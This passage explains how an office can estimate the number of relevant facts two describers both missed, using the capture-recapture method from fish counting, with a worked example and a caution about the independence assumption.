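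The office can at least estimate how many facts are missing, using a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose one describer lists 12 facts that could affect the answer, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second describer found 8 of the first one's 12 facts, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all such facts, its list of 10 implies a total of 15. The two lists contain 14 different facts, so about one is probably missing. The method assumes that the describers find facts independently. If both tend to notice facts about fish and overlook facts about villages, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.
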